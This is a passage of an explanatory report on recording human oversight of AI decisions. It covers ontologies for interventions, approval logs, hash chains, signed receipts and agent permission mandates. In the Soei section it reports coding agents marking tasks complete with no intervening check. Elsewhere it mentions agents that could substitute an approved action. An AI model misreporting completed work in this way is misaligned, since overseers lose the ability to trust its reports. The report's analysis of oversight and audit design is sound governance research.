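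Some decisions have no agreed right answer, so nobody can plant an error. Two competent officers may disagree about a borderline loan, and definitions of fairness conflict. A bank can still test whether its officers are consistent. It could give them pairs of fictitious applications that differ only in the applicant's name, each with a recommendation to refuse, and compare how often they override it.

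## Proposed vocabularies for recording human intervention

Tests with planted errors measure how well officers review, but a bank must also decide how to record each real review. Two research proposals from 2026 offer vocabularies for this. Janssen's ontology describes a human intervention by six properties and puts dates on the authority behind it. The interaction-trace schema records how roles and authority shift between people and an AI system during a task. Both are more specific than the standards about what matters in an intervention. Their main weakness is that several fields record a conclusion, such as "understood the logic: true", when an investigator would need the evidence for it.

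### Ontologies and validation shapes

In computing, an ontology is a formal vocabulary that software can read. It defines kinds of things, such as people, decisions and policy versions, and the properties and links they can have. A bank could use one to record that a review contributed to the refusal of application 4711, by connecting the entries for the review and the refusal with an agreed type of link. A regulator's software could then interpret that link the same way at every bank that uses the ontology.

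A validation shape is a set of conditions for one kind of entry. Software compares each entry with the shape and reports anything missing or badly formed. For example, a shape for loan decisions might require a date and a link to an applicant. Janssen writes his shapes in SHACL, a language from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards.

Shapes check the form of an entry, so an entry with the wrong date can still pass. Janssen's files include a warning that a successful check shows structural completeness, not compliance with the AI Act, the GDPR or any other law.

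### The 23 slots

Janssen calls his ontology the Minimum Conceptual Set. He chose its contents so that every operative provision in certain articles of the GDPR and the AI Act, including the AI Act's Articles 12, 14 and 26, has at least one matching concept. The set has 23 "slots", each holding one concept or a small family of concepts. Twelve describe what people and software agents did, and eleven describe the evidence that a supervisory authority would need.

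| Layer | Subject | Slots |
|---|---|---|
| Agent behaviour (12) | Who acted | Agent; legal role |
| | What happened | Activity; tool call; memory access |
| | Personal data | Data subject; personal data; purpose; legal basis; consent |
| | The decision | Decision; human intervention |
| Supervisory evidence (11) | Rules and authority | Policy and its versions; grant of authority |
| | Legal setting | Risk class; intended purpose; sector rules; competent authority |
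| | Origins | Provenance chain |
| | Monitoring | Log event; monitoring observation; drift indicator |
| | Evidence and incidents | One slot for items of evidence, serious incidents, and automated decisions judged under rules other than Article 22 of the GDPR |

Seven slots come from existing vocabularies. PROV-O, a W3C Recommendation since 2013 that describes who did what and what each thing derives from, supplies two of them, the activity and the provenance chain. The other five, which cover personal data, come from the Data Privacy Vocabulary, published by a W3C community group. It has a lower status than a Recommendation, and no EU or national data protection authority has endorsed it as an authoritative version of the GDPR's concepts.

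Janssen had to write the part on human intervention himself. PROV-O can link an activity to the person who carried it out, but it has no concept of human oversight. The Data Privacy Vocabulary has an extension for the AI Act, with terms for providers' and deployers' oversight measures. Like most of the Act's documents, these terms describe arrangements, not what an overseer did in a particular case.

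### Six properties of an intervention

Janssen (2026), in *MCS v0.5.1 Companion Pack*, defines the values that each property of an intervention can take:

| Property | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to deviate | The reviewer has documented authority to override the system | True or false |
| Understanding of the logic | The reviewer has a documented understanding of how the system decides | True or false |
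| Relevant data considered | The reviewer documented considering the relevant facts of the case | True or false |
| Margin of discretion | The role allows real judgement | True or false |
| Duration | Time spent on the intervention | Seconds |
| Authority exercised | Reviewers use their authority in practice | True or false |

Most of these come from the EU regulators' guidelines on Article 22 of the GDPR and from Dutch guidance of July 2025. Janssen added "authority exercised" because of a dispute between Uber and four drivers it had dismissed for alleged fraud. In March 2021 an Amsterdam district court accepted that a whole team had made the decision and held that Article 22 therefore did not apply. The court of appeal reversed that ruling in April 2023. It found no proof that the reviewers in Uber's Kraków office had the necessary authority and competence, and called their review "not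 much more than a purely symbolic act".

An entry for application 4711 might look like this:

```
Intervention on decision 4711
   authority to deviate          true
   understanding of the logic    true
   relevant data considered      true
   margin of discretion          true
   duration                      12 seconds
   authority exercised           false
```

The entry has all six values that Janssen's shape for interventions is meant to check, but it would still fail his test of whether the intervention was meaningful. When he classifies court cases, he treats a decision as solely automated unless all six properties hold, with a duration above the threshold. His documents are inconsistent on this, since a formula in the same paper leaves out duration and requires "authority exercised" only under a stricter reading of the law.

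The entry also lacks three things an investigator would look for: the action taken, the reviewer's identity and a link to the assignment that gave her authority. None of the six properties describes the action, so approving, rejecting and escalating would look alike. The ontology has classes for people and for grants of authority, so a bank could add links to the reviewer and her assignment, but it would have to create its own types for the actions.

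### Duration and exercised authority

Janssen checks the review's duration against his non-statutory minimum, which is 60 seconds by default. He bases this on the Dutch requirement that a review be more than symbolic and on his working assumption that a symbolic review can take under a minute.

If "authority exercised" describes a single review, the entry is "false" for an officer who studies a file for an hour and agrees with the system, because she has not used her authority to deviate. Janssen instead bases the property on the share of decisions in which reviewers depart from the system. He suggests a threshold of 10 percent, which he describes as illustrative and without a basis in case law.

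A threshold like that can favor reviewers who catch fewer errors. Suppose again that 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong. A team that caught every error and changed nothing else would override 5 percent and fail. A team that overrode 11 percent at random would pass, although it would catch only five or six of the errors and overturn about 105 correct recommendations. A bank with an accurate system would find it especially hard to meet the threshold without overriding correct recommendations.

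### Two readings of Article 22

Regulators disagree about when human review takes a decision outside Article 22. Janssen provides one set of shapes inspired by the more permissive Dutch position and another inspired by stricter French and German guidance. Software can run both sets on the same records.

The two sets also use different measures of how strongly a decision draws on a score, which was the central question in the SCHUFA case. Under the permissive set, the bank changes each score by 10 percent of the range and runs the decision again. If more than half of the decisions change, they count as drawing strongly on the score. The test is easy to run when software makes the final decision. If an officer makes it, the bank would have to ask her to decide the same applications again with the changed scores, preferably without her recognising them.

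Under the stricter set, any one of three signs is enough: the score comes from a specialised scoring model, at least 90 percent of people with an insufficient score are refused, or no adequate human intervention is on record. Janssen took the first sign from a January 2026 case in Wiesbaden, Germany. The court considered a SCHUFA score made specially for one bank and treated the existence of a specialised model as evidence of strong reliance, without any measurement.

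The choice could decide the outcome for the bank whose officers confirmed 990 of 1,000 recommended refusals. Under the stricter set, the refusals would count as drawing strongly on the score because the confirmation rate, 99 percent, is above 90 percent. The officers' override rate of 1 percent would also fall short of the illustrative 10 percent, so "authority exercised" would be recorded as "false" and their reviews would not count as meaningful. Under the permissive set, the same reviews could keep the refusals outside Article 22 if the other properties were true. The software would flag the difference, and the bank would have to raise the quality of its reviews, treat the countries differently or discuss the matter with the authorities.

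### Dates on authority and policy

The ontology is strongest in how it represents authority that changes over time. A grant of authority has a start, an end and a scope, and can link to the wider grant it derives from. A revocation is a separate event with its own time. Each version of a policy has dates and a link to the version it replaces.

For a bank, the entries might read:

```
grant 88       decide refusals up to €50,000    1 March to 31 August
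revocation 9   withdraws grant 88               10 June, 09:00
policy v6      lending rules                    1 May to 30 June
policy v7      replaces v6                      from 1 July
```

If an officer relied on grant 88 to confirm a refusal on 12 June, an investigator could work out that her authority had ended two days earlier and that version 6 of the rules applied. The investigator would be relying on dates that the bank entered for other purposes, which are better evidence than a statement by the officer or a manager that she had authority.

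Janssen's shapes check that a grant has dates and a scope, that a revocation has a time and a link to what prompted it, and that the dates of successive policy versions do not overlap. Checking whether the officer clicked while her grant was in force would take a further query, which would work only if the bank had linked the click to the grant.

A revocation can block new work, cancel queued work, stop work in progress, send recent work for review, and mark earlier results as stale. By default it only blocks new work and marks earlier results as stale, because stopping an agent halfway through a payment could do more harm than letting it finish.

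Authority can also pass down a chain, for example when a manager authorises an AI agent and that agent authorises another. Janssen states what should happen in temporal logic, a notation for how things change over time:

□ (R(d₁) ∧ Sub\*(d₁, d₂) → ◇ R(d₂))

R(d) means that grant d is revoked, and Sub\*(d₁, d₂) means that d₂ derives from d₁, directly or through other grants. The symbol □ means "always" and ◇ means "at some later point". The formula means that whenever someone revokes a grant, every grant derived from it is eventually revoked too. "Eventually" allows any delay, so a system that let the second agent keep approving refunds for a month would still satisfy the formula. Janssen therefore adds a version with a time limit, and suggests about one second. He had written a model of the process but had not yet run the software that would check it.

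A related field flags whether a decision was "executed under revoked authority". Its default is "false", so a system that never checked for revocations would leave the same entry as one that checked and found none.

### The survey and the 25 cases

Janssen supports his design with a survey and a sample of enforcement cases. In the survey, he rated 14 vocabularies and groups of standards on 18 concepts. He marked a concept "present" if the source defined it formally and "partial" if the source only described it in prose. He found one formal definition of human oversight, in a commercial product called Skan Agentic Ontology of Work. Eight of the other sources covered it partially and five not at all.

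The survey is less informative about standards than about software vocabularies, because standards written in prose could score no higher than "partial", however explicit they were. It also leaves out ISO/IEC 24970, so it only weakly supports the claim that no current framework produces an adequate record.

The 25 cases include SCHUFA and disputes over facial recognition in schools. Janssen classified 15 as solely automated decisions and three as decisions with meaningful human help. Six depended on other rules, such as the need for a lawful basis, and one was pending. He warns that these proportions do not describe automated decisions in general, because people tend to litigate where the human contribution is in doubt. The sample also counts some disputes more than once. The Uber dismissals appear once for each of the two courts, and an Italian case about reputation scores appears once for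 the regulator and once for the appeal.

Janssen did all the coding alone, on 23 April 2026. He planned to repeat it himself two weeks later, but a repeat by the same person cannot reveal a bias that affects both rounds. The independent second coding had not happened when he released the files on 25 April. He lists its result as "not produced" and plans to report it in version 0.6.

He will measure agreement between the coders with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance would produce:

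κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Here p is the share of cases on which the coders agree and c is the share on which they would agree by chance. If the second coder used the four outcomes as often as Janssen did, c would be 0.60² + 0.12² + 0.24² + 0.04² ≈ 0.43. The coders would then have to agree on 21 of the 25 cases to reach his target of 0.70. He would revise the coding rules if the result were below 0.60.

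The second coder's sheet omits Janssen's classifications but keeps a column for the legal provision behind each decision. If Janssen has filled in that column, it reveals most of the answer for the six cases that were decided under other rules, so the coders could agree on those cases without interpreting the facts in the same way.

No organisation had used the ontology in live operation by April 2026, and no authority had received records in its format. Apparens presents it as a working paper, not as a reference architecture. Janssen expects adoption to favour large organisations and consultancies like his own. He estimates that a consultancy's help would cost a small company €25,000 to €100,000 a year. Small companies could replace some monitoring records with a structured written account, but would still need full entries for interventions, grants and policy versions.

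### The interaction-trace schema

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are insufficient when people and AI systems do high-risk work together. Many serious failures begin with unclear roles, poor delegation or uncorrected misunderstandings. The paper calls the missing information the interaction-trace gap and proposes a minimum schema with six kinds of record.

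It illustrates the schema with an invented hiring workflow. In a company where an AI tool scores applicants and a manager decides whom to interview, the six kinds of record might hold entries like these:

| Kind of record | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Authority transition | The recruiter passes the shortlist to the manager for decision |
| Declared and observed role | Declared: the tool advises. Observed: the manager rejected all 60 low-scoring applicants in four minutes |
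| Oversight checkpoint | The software holds each rejection until the manager responds |
| Repair episode | The manager sees that the tool misread a foreign degree, and restores the applicant |
| Grounding signal | The manager opened the parts of the CV that the score relied on |
| Final decision ownership | The manager |

The comparison of declared and observed roles is the most useful addition. An organisation's documents nearly always describe its AI as advisory. The ICO's hiring manager works under that description but only glances at candidates marked "red". In the SCHUFA case, the German court's finding about what lenders did with low scores mattered more than who formally made the decision. A schema that records the two roles separately makes the difference visible before a complaint reaches a court.

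The paper's other example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket being issued, but another page on the website ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada refused to pay. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and rejected its argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

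Several of the six kinds of record fit these events. Air Canada treated the chatbot as a source of general information, but Moffatt, a customer, relied on it for the terms of a refund. A record of grounding might have shown that the answer contradicted the airline's own policy page, and a repair episode could have begun when Moffatt complained. The case gives less support for recording "final decision ownership". If Air Canada's log had named the chatbot as the owner of the answer, the airline would still have been liable, because the tribunal decided liability by applying the law. Moffatt's screenshot of the conversation was enough to prove what the chatbot had written.

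The paper describes the schema as a technical interpretation of Article 12. A regulator might accept that interpretation for some systems, but Article 12 does not mention authority transitions or repair episodes. Janssen's argument from Article 14 is stronger, because it concerns proof and does not depend on a duty to record.

### The two proposals compared

| What an investigator wants to know | Janssen | *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* |
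|---|---|---|
| Who decided? | Person, software or organisation, with dated legal roles | Final decision ownership |
| On what authority? | Dated grant with scope and revocation; "authority to deviate" | Authority transitions |
| What was the AI's part? | Intended purpose; three types of decision | Declared and observed role |
| What did the person know? | "Understanding of the logic"; "relevant data considered" | Grounding signals |
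| Did a review take place? | Intervention, with duration | Oversight checkpoints |
| Could the person decide otherwise? | "Margin of discretion"; "authority exercised" | Partly, through authority transitions and observed role |
| Which rules applied? | Dated policy version | No separate kind of record |
| Did anyone correct a mistake? | Serious incidents and revocations only | Repair episodes |

Janssen's ontology is better for legal questions about a single moment, such as whether a grant was valid at 10:14. The interaction-trace schema covers more of what happens between the first output and the final decision, including small corrections that never become incidents. The two would combine fairly well, since a bank could record an authority transition as a link to one of Janssen's grants, which would give the transition a scope and an end date.

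Neither proposal has separate terms for all the oversight actions. "Intervention" in one and "oversight checkpoint" in the other could each cover an approval, a rejection or an escalation. Northbank and Southbank could therefore adopt either proposal and still count overrides differently, unless they also agreed on types for those actions.

### Observed, inferred and asserted fields

The fields differ in where their values come from. Software can record some facts as they happen, such as the time of a click. Someone can infer others, such as the role a tool plays in practice, from several observations. The rest are assertions, which are only as reliable as the person or organisation that makes them.

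| Field | How it is known | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Observed, as time between two events on screen | Activity during that time |
| Authority to deviate | Asserted | A dated grant and the options on the screen |
| Understanding of the logic | Asserted | Results of planted-error tests |
| Relevant data considered | Asserted, or inferred from files opened | Reasons that mention facts of the case |
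| Margin of discretion | Asserted | What happened after earlier overrides |
| Authority exercised | Inferred from many decisions | Independent checks of which overrides were right |
| Authority transition | Observed, if software controls the handover | A dated grant to the new decision-maker |
| Declared role | Asserted in a document | The observed role |
| Observed role | Inferred from many decisions | The underlying decisions |
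| Oversight checkpoint | Observed | What the person examined there |
| Repair episode | Partly observed, partly inferred | The output before and after correction |
| Grounding signal | Partly observed, partly inferred | The source that the person opened |
| Final decision ownership | Asserted | Law, contracts and the dated grant |

Four of Janssen's six properties are assertions, and they concern what an investigator would most want to test. An entry reading "authority to deviate: true" meets his own criterion for an adequate record only if whoever made it had already established that it was true.

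The organisation also has a reason to enter "true". Under Janssen's test, a single "false" reclassifies a decision made with meaningful human help as a solely automated one, which Article 22 restricts. A bank that recorded an officer's poor understanding of the system would be documenting its own breach.

Labels that outsiders add afterwards have a similar weakness. *Canonical Procedural Actions* (2026) is a protocol for labelling the steps in records of AI agents that use tools. When a customer replies to an agent, the reply may supply a detail, choose between options, or authorise a change, and the record often does not show which. The protocol therefore gives all three the same label, with a warning that the label cannot establish explicit authorisation. Another label contains the word "authorized", but it reflects the annotator's decision and does not verify that the action complied with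 any policy. Similarly, the loan officer's "confirm" may mean "I agree", "I have seen this" or "show me the next file".

Logs capture even basic facts about human review only if someone has built the system to record them. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that added logging to its AI product partly to meet Article 12. The team could trace each request in detail, but the logs identified only the customer organisation, not the person who checked a result. Recording individuals would have required changes to how users log in and could have raised privacy objections. Without those changes, a field for the reviewer's name would have stayed empty or been filled in from memory.

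*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) describes another schema, which includes a "human override record" meant to capture whether a person's judgement was independent. Software cannot observe independence, but it can hide the system's recommendation until the officer has entered her own view, and record both in that order. That record would be much better evidence than a field labelled "independent".

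Janssen partly allows for these differences by giving evidence a reliability weight according to its source. His illustrative defaults are 0.90 for an outside audit, 0.85 for a system log and 0.60 for a person's attestation. The weights fall as the evidence ages. An attestation loses half its weight every three months, so after six months its weight is 0.60 × 0.5² = 0.15. This makes sense for a statement about a continuing state of affairs, such as whether officers understand the current system, but less sense for an officer's note about the documents on her screen at the time, because the note doesn't become less accurate with age.

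The weights also attach to items of evidence, whereas a "true" value recorded for an intervention has no built-in place for its source. A bank could fix this by treating each true-or-false value as a conclusion and linking it to its supporting evidence. "Authority to deviate" would link to the officer's grant of authority and a record of the buttons she could press, and "understanding of the logic" would link to her latest test results on that version of the system. An investigator could then check the bank's conclusion and reject it if the evidence contradicted it.

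## Approval records and signed statements for AI agents

Software security engineers have begun to supply this kind of supporting evidence for one form of oversight, approving an AI agent's actions before it takes them. An agent that can delete a database or send a payment is a security risk, so engineers want to know who approved each dangerous step and whether anyone has altered the log since.

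### OWASP requirement 12.4.2

OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* lists 191 security requirements, each written so that an assessor can test it. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, released version 1.0 in 2026. The standard is voluntary, but OWASP suggests that buyers cite individual requirements when they assess AI vendors, so a bank could write one into a contract.

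Requirement 12.4.2, as *Agentic process evidence* quotes it, calls for audit logs that capture "security-critical proactive actions, including approver identity, timestamp, action parameters, and decision outcomes". "Proactive" probably refers to actions that an agent starts on its own initiative, since a March 2026 draft of the chapter, *C13 監視、ログ記録、異常検出 (Monitoring, Logging & Anomaly Detection)*, uses the word that way. Suppose an agent notices a database that nobody seems to use and proposes deleting it. An entry with the four fields might look like this:

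```
Approver            engineer 31
Time                15:02:10
Action parameters   delete database "orders-old"
Decision            approved
```

This is a partial representation of an oversight action. It identifies the person, what they decided on and what they decided. It also covers agreement as well as refusal, whereas the examples in the ISO/IEC 24970 draft cover only overrides. But the requirement sets no format for the fields, so "approver identity" could be a personal login or a shared mailbox. It also defines no links to other records, and it leaves most of the investigator's questions open:

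| Question | Requirement 12.4.2 |
|---|---|
| Who acted? | Approver identity |
| On what authority? | Not listed |
| Having seen what? | What the agent proposed, but not what the screen displayed |
| Under which policy version? | Not listed |
| With what power to decide otherwise? | Not listed |

The approver's reasons are missing too. *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon Web Services, recommends logging the reviewer's reasons along with their identity and the time.

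The requirement would probably not apply to application 4711, because the loan system only assesses applications that people submit. It may not apply to every agent either. In the March draft, what appears to be an earlier version of the requirement applied only at level 3, which OWASP intends for settings such as critical infrastructure and regulated industries. OWASP recommends at least level 2 for most production systems, so a company should check which level the requirement has in the released text.

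Other requirements may extend the list of actions to log. In June, *feat(C12): consolidate logging requirements from all chapters into C12* (Rico Komenda, 2026) moved several requirements into the draft's logging chapter, including one on override commands and kill-switch activations. *OWASP AISVS 1.0* (Beard) reports that the released chapter on agents covers kill switches and human approval for high-impact actions. If the release also kept the requirement that Komenda moved, the standard provides for logging approvals, overrides and kill-switch activations.

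### A hash chain with three entries

A log of approvals is of little use as evidence if the company can edit it without being detected. Engineers guard against this with hash functions, which turn a text of any length into a short code called a hash or digest. The same text always gives the same code, and changing the text almost certainly changes the code.

Suppose a support agent proposes refunds and two employees, Lena and Omar, approve them. A toy hash function could take the previous hash, multiply it by 7, add the amount of the refund and keep the last three digits:

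| Entry | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Lena approves €200 | 0 × 7 + 200 = 200 | 200 |
| 2. Omar approves €350 | 200 × 7 + 350 = 1,750 | 750 |
| 3. Lena approves €80 | 750 × 7 + 80 = 5,330 | 330 |

Each hash depends on the one before it, so the entries form a hash chain. In general,

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

where rᵢ is entry i, H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two texts together. If someone later changes Omar's refund to €950, the second hash becomes 350 and the third becomes 530. An auditor who had noted down 330 would know that the log had changed.

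The toy function is easy to cheat because it ignores the names, and a refund of €1,350 would also give 750. SHA-256, a standard hash function, covers every character of an entry, and its design makes it practically impossible to find a different text with the same hash.

A digital signature links a hash to a signer, who produces the signature with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check it. If the company signs the hash 330, it cannot plausibly deny later that it issued a log with that hash.

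Neither technique helps with everything that can go wrong. Suppose the auditor holds the signed hash 330, except where the table says otherwise:

| What happens | Does the auditor notice? |
|---|---|
| Someone changes Omar's €350 to €950 | Yes, the last hash becomes 530 |
| The company deletes Omar's entry and recalculates the chain | Yes, the last hash becomes 480 |
| The company does the same before it gives the auditor any hash | No |
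| Omar approves another refund by phone and nobody logs it | No |
| Lena approved entry 2 with Omar's login | No |
| Omar clicked "approve" without reading the request | No |

The chain and the signature show that the log is the one the company signed, but not that its entries are true, that it is complete or that anyone paid attention. They reveal a deletion only if it happened after someone outside the company obtained a hash.

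### Signatures by the approver

It matters who holds the signing key. In most approval logs, the company's software signs the entry, and Omar's name is only text in it. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) proposes that approvers sign each action with keys they hold themselves. It is an Internet-Draft, a working proposal rather than an adopted internet standard. Schrock works for EMILIA Protocol, the company behind the method.

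In the draft's example, an agent proposes a bank transfer of $2.4 million that needs two approvers. Each approver signs a record containing a hash of the exact transfer, the version of the payments policy and an expiry time 15 minutes later. The agent cannot approve its own proposal. It can give one of six reasons for involving a person, such as irreversibility, the size of the action or a lack of authority. An investigator could sort escalations by this reason, although Schrock treats it as the agent's claim.

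Signing the exact action prevents a substitution that a plain log might miss. Otherwise, an agent could get approval to delete "orders-old" and then use it to delete "orders". An April 2026 draft of OWASP's chapter on agents, *C9 Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security*, has similar rules. The system must show approvers the complete parameters, tie the approval to those parameters, accept it only once and reject it after it expires.

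Schrock's draft also requires the approver's software to build the on-screen description from the transfer itself, and an optional field holds a hash of the displayed text. But Schrock acknowledges that a valid receipt does not prove that the text appeared on the screen, that the approver understood the transfer or that the bank carried it out. The receipt identifies a key, which a directory links to a person. If the directory lists Lena's key under Omar's name, a receipt that Lena signs will pass every check as Omar's approval.

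### Agentic Process Evidence

An approval record still leaves out how the agent produced what the person approved. In software development, the lasting result is a commit, a saved set of code changes. A commit identifies an author and shows what changed, but not which agent sessions led to it or which tools they used. In October 2026 JFrog, a software company, proposed a format called Agentic Process Evidence to fill this gap. It works in four steps:

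1. **Capture.** Software attached to the agent logs each session. The log includes the user's instructions, the model's written reasoning and replies, and every use of a tool.
2. **Bind.** Once someone commits the code, the software lists the sessions that affected it, with the location and SHA-256 hash of each log. This has to wait for the commit, which usually has no identifier when the first session starts.
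3. **Sign.** The software puts the list, the commit's identifier and details such as the model and the people responsible into a statement, and signs it. A registry stores the statement and the logs.
4. **Check.** Before the code moves towards release, a gate checks that an authorised signer signed the statement, that it concerns this commit and that each log still matches its hash. The gate then applies the company's policies, such as a rule that a person must have reviewed the code. It blocks the code if the statement is missing or a check fails.

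The second step connects an outcome to the sessions that produced it, which is a relation in Janssen's sense. If a tool later turns out to be compromised, a company could find every commit the tool affected.

The gate also has to treat a missing record as a failure. On GitHub, a widely used code-sharing platform, a required check that reports "skipped" counts as satisfied, so a careless setup could skip the check when the record is missing and let the code through.

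### "Owner" and "reviewers"

Two fields in the statement concern people. "Owner" is compulsory and holds the login or email address of the accountable user. "Reviewers" lists the human overseers and is optional in the general format. The paper's four worked examples fill them in differently:

| Example | Owner | Reviewers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer writes code with an agent | ada@myorg.com | ada@myorg.com | COMPLETED |
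| An agent writes code alone | ada@myorg.com | None | COMPLETED |
| An agent reviews code | A team's address | None | APPROVED |
| An agent handles a customer's case | A team's address | None | COMPLETED |

In the first example, the owner and the reviewer are the same person because the template for that kind of work defines the reviewer as the developer who owns the commit. Ada may well supervise the agent carefully, but nobody else has checked the result. Schrock's rule against approving one's own proposal would not necessarily prevent her from reviewing the work, since his draft expects the initiator to be an agent. A company that wants independent review could add a rule at the gate requiring at least one reviewer other than the owner.

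In the second example, "owner" means the identity under which the agent runs. Ada did not have to look at anything, so the field establishes little about supervision. Keeping the owner and reviewer fields separate is useful because a policy that requires a reviewer would block this commit.

"Reviewers" is still only a list of names. It doesn't record when each review took place, what the reviewer decided or what they opened. In the third example the result is "APPROVED", but an AI agent gave the approval. An auditor who counted approvals by the result field would include some in which no person took part.

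The software that compiles the statement also signs it, so the signature in the first example is not Ada's. *Agentic process evidence* acknowledges that a valid signature does not show that the claims are true or that the software captured every session. In its first example, the commit was created at 09:10:44, but in the third, an agent began reviewing the same commit at 09:10:00, 44 seconds earlier. The examples are invented and the mismatch is probably a mistake, but software could still produce valid signatures for both statements.

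The design also includes an AI system that reads the session logs and reports whether the agent followed written policies. The reports could direct people to the cases that need attention, but they would not be evidence that a person looked at those cases.

The paper describes a design but gives no operating results, so it is unknown how often the gate would stop bad code or block good code. JFrog also has a commercial interest because it sells the kind of registry software that stores the logs in the examples.

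### Mandato and permission to run unattended

People approve most agent actions in advance, by class, rather than one at a time. Often the only record of that decision is a setting in the software. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) proposes that the person responsible sign the decision.

The signed document, called a mandate, contains a set of grants. Each grant covers one tool, the conditions for using it, an optional quota and an oversight class. A manager at a shop might sign these:

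| Grant | Oversight class | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds up to €50 | auto | The refund goes ahead |
| Refunds from €50.01 to €500 | confirm | The refund waits for a person |
| Refunds to staff accounts | forbid | The software blocks the refund and logs the attempt |

A proxy program between the agent and its tools checks every request against the mandate and blocks any that no grant covers. It logs the request, the decision, the conditions it checked and the version of the mandate. When a refund needs confirmation, the employee sees the refund request next to the clause that requires confirmation.

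This shows an investigator who allowed a class of action to run without supervision, information that neither requirement 12.4.2 nor Agentic Process Evidence provides. For the false tip to the Philadelphia police, such a grant could have shown who had allowed the model to submit forms on live websites.

Under Mandato, an agent can pass on only part of its authority, and "confirm" cannot become "auto" further down the chain. The proxy blocks an action if its list of withdrawn mandates is too old, which would avoid the problem of payment software that keeps permitting refunds until its midnight update.

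The rules need more work where grants overlap. A €30 refund to a staff account matches both the first and third grants. Under Racioppi's formula, the proxy permits an action if at least one matching grant is "auto", so the refund would go ahead even though the manager had forbidden it.

To make deletions harder to hide, the proxy regularly obtains a timestamp for the log's hashes from an outside service. Racioppi concedes that the company could still suppress entries before the next timestamp. The mandate limits what an agent may do, but it does not ensure that the agent's choices are sensible. For example, an agent could grant a thousand unjustified refunds of €40 if the manager set no quota.

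Mandato is under construction and has no results yet. Racioppi plans to measure how long people take to confirm requests and how often they abandon them, which would help show whether the confirmations are workable.

### Soei and evidence captured at the time

Both designs depend on software that records events as they happen. Khan and Kumar K S (2026), two researchers at Intel, offer measurements in *Soei* that support this approach. They ran a prototype on the records of 45 real sessions with coding agents between April and October 2026.

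One principle is to store evidence before interpreting it. If a program stores only its conclusion that a task is "done", nobody can test that conclusion later with a better rule, so the program should also store the edits and the tests in order.

Khan and Kumar K S found that agents marked 322 to-do items as complete after editing code, and in 186 cases (57.8 percent) there was no check between the edit and the claim of completion. They also estimate that 23.4 percent of episodes in which an agent edited code ended without an independent check after the last edit (95 percent confidence interval 17.1 to 35.7 percent). The estimate depends on how software recognises a check, and four versions of that software gave uncorrected rates between 25.1 and 42.1 percent. These checks include automated tests, so the figures do not measure human oversight, but they show why an investigator should also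 treat "approved" as a claim that needs evidence.

Reconstructing events afterwards would have failed for much of this work. Nineteen of the 45 sessions lasted more than 24 hours, and a tool that kept only the latest two mebibytes would have lost 48.1 percent of the recorded data. Timing was also a poor guide to which sessions were connected. Linking sessions less than ten minutes apart identified only 6 of the 24 pairs in which one session reused another's files, because the typical gap was more than a week. Tracking where each file came from identified all 24.

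The prototype also distinguishes a request from its result. Of 3,548 file changes that agents requested, 40 never succeeded, although a log written at the time of the request would show them as made. An approval log needs the same distinction, because a person may approve an action that then fails. Requirement 12.4.2 covers the outcome of the decision, which may differ from the outcome of the action.

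However, complete records can contain sensitive data. Khan and Kumar K S found text that looked like passwords or access keys in 1,326 records from 16 of the 45 sessions. Their own log therefore omits content and stores only facts such as the type of event and whether it succeeded. It takes up 20 percent as much space as the original records, but an investigator could not learn from it what an approver had read. Agentic Process Evidence keeps the full session logs and allows them to be deleted later. After deletion, the hash can confirm a copy that someone else has kept but cannot restore the text.

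Mandato compromises by storing hashes of sensitive values instead of the values. The company can reveal a value later and prove that it is the original. A plain hash would not protect something as easy to guess as a refund amount, because anyone could hash every amount from €1 to €500 and look for a match. Schrock's draft addresses this by adding random data, known as salt, before hashing. The company then has to keep both the salt and the value, or it cannot prove what the approver agreed to.

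## Building a complete oversight record

A bank could answer most of the investigator's questions about application 4711 by combining parts of these designs. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) comes closest to a ready-made format. Its schema includes a decision's inputs, the system's version and confidence, any human override and a hash chain.

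The schema requires the reviewer's identity and reasons for every override. If a bank officer agrees with a model's recommendation, though, the only required entry about her review is "override occurred: false". The bank can avoid this gap by logging her review as a separate human decision linked to the recommendation. The schema then requires her identity and reasons whether or not she agreed.

Suppose the bank does this and adds the fields that the schema lacks. The refusal takes place on 12 May 2028.

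### The decision, the officer and her authority

The record needs the versions of both the application and the system to show what the officer's decision was based on. An applicant may upload a new payslip after the system has scored the old one. The record also needs the system's settings, because the same model will recommend different outcomes if the bank moves the cut-off score from 600 to 560. Each approval record in *ANASSA* (2026), a design for AI agents that work with spatial data, similarly includes the exact revision of the plan that the person approved.

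The record should also show why the case reached an officer. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI assurance in public services, points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers. If the bank sent officers only the refusals with low confidence scores, they would never see the mistakes the system made with high confidence.

The next fields identify the person and her role. Gaube and colleagues tried out their oversight template on a hiring process with two designated overseers and found a risk that neither would feel responsible. The record therefore names one person who is responsible for this decision. It also links to her training and a recent test of her team, so an investigator can judge her competence from evidence.

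As evidence of the officer's authority, the record links to the officer's grant and gives the time the software checked it. It also gives the age of the register the software consulted, because an out-of-date register might not show a recent withdrawal.

### What she saw and what she could do

The information shown on the screen is the easiest to lose. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval* (Phiri, 2026), a discussion on a European Commission forum, describes a clinician who overrides a confident AI recommendation. Six months later, the hospital can probably show that the override happened, but it may be unable to show what the clinician saw or whether intervention was still possible. One participant, Royce Priem, argues that these facts exist only at the moment of decision, so later documentation cannot recover them.

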